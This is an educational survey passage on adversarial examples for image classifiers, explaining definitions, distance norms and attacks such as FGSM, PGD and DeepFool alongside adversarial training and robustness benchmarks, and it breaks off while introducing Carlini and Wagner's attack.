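# Adversarial examples for image classifiers: changing pixel values, image geometry and the 3D scene

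## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker can change

An adversarial example is an input designed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. The best-known ones are photographs. In the standard illustration, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, then labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a faint layer of computed noise, although the picture still looks the same to a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that modern image classifiers have this weakness, and it has proved hard to fix. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem, yet judge it largely unsolved.

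Besides adding noise, an attacker can tint a picture, rotate it or bend it slightly. The attacker can instead change the object, the lighting or the camera before the picture is taken.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness value or, in a colour image, three values for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1 and treat the image as a list of numbers, x. An image classifier is a function f that takes x and returns one score, or logit, for each class. Its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score.

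Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in size. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, some of them obscure, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog.

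The loss L measures how badly the scores disagree with a given label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for y. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each value in the image increases. Developers train a neural network using the gradient with respect to its weights, holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use ∇ₓL to adjust the image to raise the loss.

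### Two conditions

An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier's prediction changes but a person still sees the same thing in the image. A computer can immediately check whether the prediction changed. The other condition depends on human judgement, and researchers handle it in several ways.

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) puts the human into the definition as an "oracle", a decision process that supplies the true labels. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) allows the attacker any transformation at all, provided the content survives it. The more common move is to replace the person with a formula. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as

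F(x) = c, F(x′) ≠ c, D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c is the correct class, D is some measure of distance between images and ε is a small threshold. Nobody then has to look at x′. Researchers simply carry the label of the original over to the altered image, which is safe only if D and ε rule out every change that would alter what a person sees.

How visibly an attacker can change the image also varies. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes changes that nobody can detect from changes that merely preserve the content. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can visibly crop the video, because viewers will tolerate it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case.

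Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, would now define an adversarial example without comparing it to an original image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) defines it as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. He includes his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". This definition suits security work but is less useful for comparing attacks, because without a starting image there is no change to measure.

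### Where a picture can change

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes how a camera image forms. Light sources emit photons, objects reflect, transmit or absorb them, and some of them reach the camera's sensor. The value recorded at a pixel therefore depends on the light, the material and shape of the surface seen at that pixel, and the camera's position. In computer graphics, simulating this process is called rendering.

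An attacker can step in at different points along the way, and the families of attack follow from that:

- **Intensity perturbations** alter the recorded values, as brightness or colour, and leave every pixel where it is.
- **Geometric perturbations** alter where things lie in the finished image, by rotating it, shifting it or deforming it smoothly.
- **3D perturbations** alter the object, its surface, the lighting or the camera before the image forms.

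These kinds of change overlap slightly. Rolling a camera about its line of sight has nearly the same effect as rotating the picture. But moving the camera around the object reveals surfaces that weren't visible in the original picture, so rearranging the original pixels can't reproduce the new view.

Changes to pixel values, image geometry and the 3D scene all produce a new list of pixel values, but they differ in how freely the attacker can choose those values. An attacker who edits pixels directly can change each value independently, whereas turning up a lamp changes thousands of values together, in a pattern that depends on the shapes in the scene. Liu and colleagues object to pixel attacks because the changes correspond to nothing that happens when a real image forms.

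### One template for all of them

The same optimisation problem covers every family. Let φ stand for the parameters the attacker controls, and let T(x; φ) be the image that results when the attacker applies them to x. The attacker then looks for

the φ that maximises L(f(T(x; φ)), y), with φ inside a budget

where y is the correct label and the budget limits how large the change may be. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give the problem in this form. They define a set of permitted images around x and ask for the one with the highest loss; one way to define the set is to take every parameter vector up to a certain length and pass it through a function that produces images. They train a neural network to act as that function, but a formula or a rendering program can do the same job.

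The parameters φ look quite different from case to case:

- For a **pixel offset**, φ is a list δ with one number per value in the image, and T(x; δ) = x + δ. The result has to stay between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to choose.
- For a **rotation and shift**, φ is one angle and two distances. T moves the image accordingly and fills each new pixel by interpolating between old ones. The attacker chooses three numbers, whatever the size of the image.
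- For a **flow field**, φ is one small displacement vector per pixel, which gives the place in the old image from which the new pixel takes its value. That makes 2,048 numbers on CIFAR-10.
- For a **scene**, φ might hold the positions of the corner points of a 3D model, the strength and direction of the light, or the pose of the object, and T is the renderer. Here x stands for the original scene instead of a finished image.

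The attacker's budget is measured in the units of the parameters, so it might be 30 degrees for one family of changes and a 3% change in brightness for another. Neither budget can be converted into the other.

If T is differentiable, the attacker can find out how to adjust φ with the chain rule:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂T · ∂T/∂φ

The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which comes from the classifier. The second is the derivative of each pixel with respect to each parameter. For a pixel offset this is trivial, since raising δ at one position raises the pixel value there by the same amount. For a scene, computing it requires a differentiable renderer, a program that produces both the image and its derivatives with respect to the scene. Liu and colleagues built one for lighting and shape. An attack that follows ∂L/∂φ is called a first-order attack.

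The attacker wants a wrong prediction, but a prediction is either right or wrong, which gives no useful gradient to follow, so the attack increases the loss instead. The loss does not always determine whether the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction could be either.

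*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) also states the problem in reverse, as finding the smallest change that alters the prediction. The size of that change is the distance from the image to the nearest boundary between classes.

Defenders also use the template in adversarial training, where a developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. Modas observes that the resulting classifier is robust mostly to the kind of change it was trained on. It may also do worse on ordinary images.

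### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, so the attacker replaces y with the target label and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. Goodfellow's example is a face-recognition lock, which an intruder can open only if the system mistakes them for someone with access. The difference matters when reading ImageNet results, because an untargeted attack counts as successful even if it only changes the prediction from dhole to dingo, a similar animal.

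Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients exactly. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the scores, others see only the predicted label, and some cannot query the model at all. Attackers who cannot query the model have to build an example on a model of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently for all of these cases, so a black-box success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could observe.

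### Measuring the size of a pixel change

For pixel offsets the budget is nearly always a limit on an ℓp norm. The general formula, for a change δ with entries δᵢ, is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three versions matter in practice. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change. The ℓ0 "norm", which needs its own definition, counts the entries that changed at all (some authors count pixels instead of values).

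Limits on the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms favour different kinds of change. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is only 0.03, but the ℓ2 norm is 1.74 and the ℓ0 norm is 3,072, the maximum. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, all three norms are 1, which is the maximum for the ℓ∞ norm.

Goodfellow prefers ℓ∞ for images because it lets an attacker make large changes without changing the picture's true class. His reason has little to do with whether the changes are invisible. He compared MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In ℓ2, the closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 further than that, by 4.8, and left it plainly a 4. In ℓ∞, the noise measured only 0.3, while digits from different classes were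 at least 0.76 apart. Limiting the change to each pixel prevents the attacker from concentrating all of it on erasing one stroke.

### When the norm and the eye disagree

In an image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white, every row has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If the image is shifted sideways by one pixel and the pattern continues at the edge, each row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A person sees the same stripes, but every pixel value has changed by 1, the largest change possible. On a 28 by 28 grid, the ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the ℓ2 distance is 28 and the ℓ0 distance is 784, the same as between an all-black image and an all-white one. A blank mid-grey image is closer to the original, at 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 14 in ℓ2.

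Raising the budget does not help, because the ℓ∞ limit would have to be 1 to allow the shifted stripes, and a limit of 1 allows every image.

Stripes are the extreme case, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person and large in any ℓp norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, after small rotations and shifts that fooled a classifier. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the 8/255 limit. Two pictures can therefore look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, and a defence that covers only small norms does not cover these examples.

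If the norm of a change is small enough, nobody will notice it, as with a change of one brightness step in 255. The thresholds that researchers actually use don't guarantee this. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images in three conditions: unaltered, altered by an attack meant to fool only the classifier, and altered by about the same amount to mislead people as well. The figures are the average share of correct answers.

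| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the starkest result, on MNIST, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each, and people then read nearly all of them as a different digit. Keeping the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) small therefore does little to ensure that people still see the same class, at least on images this simple. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against current practice, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 limit, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might be safe.

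## Changing pixel values along the gradient

The oldest attacks on image classifiers add a small number to each pixel value and use the gradient to choose the numbers. They grew out of work on spam and malware, where people had long disguised messages and files to get them past automatic filters.

### From malware filters to photographs

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented in 2013, considered a classifier with a single score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for

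the x that minimises g(x), with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. The algorithm moves x a short way in the direction in which g falls fastest. If x has left the permitted region, the algorithm puts it back on the edge, a step called projection. It then repeats both steps until g hardly falls any further.

Biggio and colleagues mainly attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it, so the attack only added them. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who couldn't see the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real one had labelled. Neural networks seemed much more robust only because g was almost flat for many malicious files, which left the algorithm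 with no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled x towards known legitimate files allowed the attack to make progress again.

They also tried the method on images, as a toy example. They trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7. The result looked only faintly like a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that classify photographs. They looked for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong class l:

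minimise ‖r‖₂, with F(x + r) = l and every value of x + r between 0 and 1

To have a gradient to follow, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition F(x + r) = l with a loss:

minimise c‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. The constant c sets how heavily large changes are penalised. If c is too high, r stays too small to change the class, and if c is too low, r is larger than it needs to be. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c, looking for one that makes r just large enough to change the class.

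"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion as the root mean square change per value. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. On MNIST, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. A distortion of about 0.06 was enough to make a small network misclassify every digit, while random noise of size 1.0 made the digits hardly readable but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

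Szegedy and colleagues also discovered transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on one half and built adversarial examples for it. They then gave these examples to two other networks, with the following error rates:

| Change to the digits | Same half, different layer sizes | Other half, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, size about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
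| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest adversarial examples transferred poorly to a second network, probably because they lie just across the first network's class boundary and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Enlarging the same changes moved many more examples across both boundaries. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small networks that classified digits and did not yet have such figures for convolutional networks, the kind usually used for photographs.

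### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS is slow, because it has to solve a whole optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only one gradient calculation. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at the original image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Suppose the budget is an ℓ∞ limit, so that each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. Each term of the sum can then be maximised separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

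x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The approximate loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the limit. The step uses the sign of the gradient because the limit is ℓ∞. Under an ℓ2 limit, the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, so pixel values with a steeper gradient change more. For a targeted attack, the formula in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the target label and subtracts the step.

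Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Classifier and data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The MNIST limit is large, at a quarter of the full brightness range, although people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1 applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with a limit such as 8/255.

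The panda image misclassified as a gibbon comes from the same paper. The classifier was GoogLeNet, and ε was 0.007 on its input scale, equivalent to one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Making FGSM's single step 16 times larger barely changes the error rate it causes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for any ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a long step goes well outside that region. Carlini and Wagner, whose own attack looks for much smaller changes, note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was meant to be fast rather than optimal.

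### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets", scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, which are too rare to turn up in a test set but close to almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the explanation was much simpler. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, so a change δ moves the score by w·δ. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε and does not depend on n.

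A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker moves each value by 1/255, a single brightness step. Each value then moves the score by only 0.00004. If all the signs match, the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical total is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

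The two changes are the same size in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but one has 388 times the effect of the other. Raising a class's logit by 5.9 multiplies the odds of that class by about 366. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixel values, the same weights and step would add only 0.03 to the logit.

Whether 5.9 is enough to change the prediction depends on how much scores normally differ between images. If each pixel value varies by about 0.25 between images and the weights have random signs, the score normally varies by about 1, so 5.9 is about six times the normal variation. But trained weights line up with patterns in real images, which makes the normal differences larger. The arithmetic therefore shows that tiny changes can add up, but not how easy a particular network is to fool.

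Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Developers build them from parts such as the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because networks made of nearly linear parts are easier to train. Several of the team's experiments support this view:

- They moved a digit further and further along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits. These formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong prediction persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to square with tiny pockets.
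- They trained networks on images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. This hardly helped against FGSM, which still caused error rates of 86–90%. Random noise has an average effect of zero on a linear score.
- They gave examples built for a maxout network to a linear softmax classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases.

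But a network made of nearly linear parts can be trained to be harder to fool. When Goodfellow and colleagues included FGSM examples in the training of a maxout network, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though its parts were the same as before. So linearity explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why ordinary training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

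### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an answer: the weights are exploitable because they pick up patterns that really do help with classification. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y·φ(x) is above zero

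and robustly useful if

the average of the lowest y·φ(x + δ) that an attacker can reach is also above zero.

A non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse that prediction. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using such features.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random and added a small change that made an ordinary classifier predict the target. They then replaced the correct label with the target label. To a person, the images look unchanged and most of the labels look wrong. They trained a new network on these images, and it classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could have learned only from the small changes, apart from a slight leak of ordinary features that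 another researcher later measured.

A second version closes that gap by giving every image of a given class the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would then do worse than chance on the test images, but the new network scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for one trained normally.

The theory also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also those that the original adversarial examples fooled most often. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer similarly, arguing that different networks learn roughly the same weights because those weights generalise.

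In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one particular set of weights. They compared two sets of CIFAR-10 examples with ε = 16/255, one from an ordinary multi-step attack and one built not to transfer to other models. They then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images slightly, as in training. About 95% of the ordinary examples kept their wrong target label, while 86% of those built not to transfer went back to the correct one. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful examples at small perturbation budgets, but examples that use non-robust features predominated at larger ones.

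Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on such images should produce a robust network. In the new test, the network's accuracy under attack was 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the separate objection that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from non-robust features alone if they were as useful as ordinary ones.

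The relabelling experiments are still hard to explain if adversarial changes are only noise. They are compatible with the linear account, because a non-robust feature can be a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. They rule out the idea that all adversarial examples arise from accidental quirks of a particular network.

### Many small steps

If the gradient is reliable only near the current image, an attack can take a short step, compute the gradient again and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They changed each pixel value by 1 at each step, then clipped the result so that no value was more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for ε = 8.

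They also tried a targeted version, which changed the image to make the classifier output the class it had rated least likely for the original. For example, a picture of a dog might be classified as an airplane.

In tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest ε. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM for ε below 48, and the least-likely-class version caused most images to be misclassified even at fairly small ε. FGSM caught up only at very large ε, where its noise makes the images unrecognizable to people too.

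Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from a random point. It is now generally known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though the attacker is climbing the loss. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each value.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient at the current image, and move each value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
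3. **Projection.** Move any value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. The attacker can also start again from another random point and keep the best result.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)))

where Π is the projection. Take a pixel value of 100 out of 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. It has to stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient there is positive, it moves to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the step leads to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, because other pixels have changed in the meantime, the value drops to 106. FGSM would have gone straight to 108 and stayed there.

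PGD is close to the 2013 loop of Biggio and colleagues, but with a sign step and a random start. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it, so an attacker who climbs from a single start might get stuck at one where the loss is relatively low. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other, but the final losses were all very similar.

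They conjectured from this that PGD is about as good as any first-order attack, so a network that withstands PGD will also withstand the others. Their experiments can't rule out a rare maximum with a much higher loss. The conjecture also covers only attackers who rely on gradients, and it is of little use where those gradients are misleading. The experiments also count against a purely linear picture, because some successful changes pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image.

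### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train more robust classifiers. With θ for the network's weights, they wrote the aim as

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most for the current weights, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this maximum loss low. If the maximum loss for an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the classifier mislabel it.

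The developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the altered images. The worst change shifts whenever the weights do, so this update might not lower the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks with ReLUs aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

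The choice of attack matters in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had reported a related problem on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their network scored 76.6% on clean images but 86–89% on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so predictable that the network had learned to recognise the label from it, an effect they called label leaking.

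Size matters too. Small networks that could classify ordinary digits well learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and ended up giving every image the same label. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider. Their adversarially trained networks had the following accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
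| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The accuracy of an MNIST network with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random starts, while the one on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the wide CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy under attack dropped sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training.

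### Accuracy under attack today

Researchers now usually compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set its results beside those of classifiers without adversarial training. These are the most robust entries under an ℓ∞ limit:

| Data and limit | Under attack | Clean images | Best ordinary classifier, clean images |
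|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Both entries date from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 figure is nearly 30 points higher than the 2017 figure of 45.8%, and the real improvement is probably greater, because AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD.

Part of the accuracy gap on clean images comes from comparing different network designs, so Bunzel also matched each robust classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were still less accurate on average, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Even the most robust ImageNet classifier gets 21% of clean images wrong, and an attacker who may change each pixel value by at most four brightness steps can raise that to 38%.

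## Smallest, sparsest and reusable pixel changes

Projected gradient descent raises the loss as far as a fixed budget allows. An attacker can instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls the two approaches fixed-budget and minimum-norm. The minimum-norm problem is harder because the attacker has to both find an adversarial example and minimize the size of the change.

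An attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives the researcher a distance for every image. Suppose these distances are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 for four images. The attacker can fool the classifier on two of the four images with a budget of 0.03, and on three with a budget of 0.1. A fixed-budget attack would have to run again for each budget. But each measured distance is an upper limit on the smallest distance possible, since a better attack might find a smaller change.

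### The shortest way to a straight boundary

Szegedy and colleagues searched for minimal changes in 2013, but their L-BFGS method was slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much faster method that treats the network as if it were linear.

Take a linear classifier with two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A change r moves the score by w·r, so to reach the boundary the attacker needs w·r = −f(x). The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. It has exactly this length if it runs parallel to w:

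r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For example, suppose an image has only two values, with weights 3 and 4, and a score of 2. The weight vector w has length 5, so r = −2/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4. Adding r changes the score by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, from 2 to zero.

The smallest change depends on how the attacker measures size. An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change as small as possible should lower both values by the same amount t. Then 3t + 4t = 2, so t = 2/7, or about 0.29. An attacker who may change only one value should lower the one with weight 4, because it has to fall by only 0.5, while the other would have to fall by 0.67.

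| What the attacker minimises | Change | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ norm | (−0.29, −0.29) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Number of values, then size | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The three solutions are similar when there are only two values, but they look very different in a photograph. In the earlier image of 150,528 values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, moving every value by one brightness step shifted the score by 5.9. To get the same shift from as few values as possible, an attacker would have to move at least 591 of them across the whole range from 0 to 1. The change would appear as scattered, extreme dots instead of a faint haze.

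### Repeating the step for a curved boundary

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so a single step of this kind usually misses it. DeepFool therefore repeats the step. At each point xᵢ it replaces the network with the linear function that has the same score and gradient there, and moves by

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

DeepFool stops when the prediction changes. With a single input value, it is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For f(x) = x² − 1, starting from x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step lowers x by 0.75, to 1.25. The next two steps lead to 1.025 and 1.0003. The steps get very close to the boundary at x = 1 without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% at the end, giving x = 0.98 and a negative score.

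With more than two classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class. It divides the gap between the current class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest boundary. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 2 is 0.4 away if the gradient difference has length 5, while one that trails by only 1 is 0.5 away if the length is 2.

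Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the average ℓ2 size of the changes as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that fooled the classifier on 90% of images.

| Classifier and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

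DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS. The size comparison with FGSM is a little unfair, because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. When DeepFool was adapted to ℓ∞ and the changes were measured in that norm instead, FGSM's were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, because each step moves toward whichever boundary looks nearest at that point. A later attack called ADef uses the same step to find small deformations of an image.

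An attack that makes unnecessarily large changes can mislead developers too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their networks for five more passes through the data, using either DeepFool or FGSM examples. With DeepFool examples, the CIFAR-10 network became about 40% more robust and its test error hardly changed. With FGSM examples, its test error rose from 11.5% to 21.2%, and some of the networks became less robust. The team suspected that the FGSM changes were so large that they sometimes altered the true class of the image. To check this, they trained networks on DeepFool changes that had been doubled and tripled in size, which also gave less robust networks.

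### Carlini and Wagner's attack

DeepFool accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen class t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replaced the condition on the prediction with a loss g, and minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

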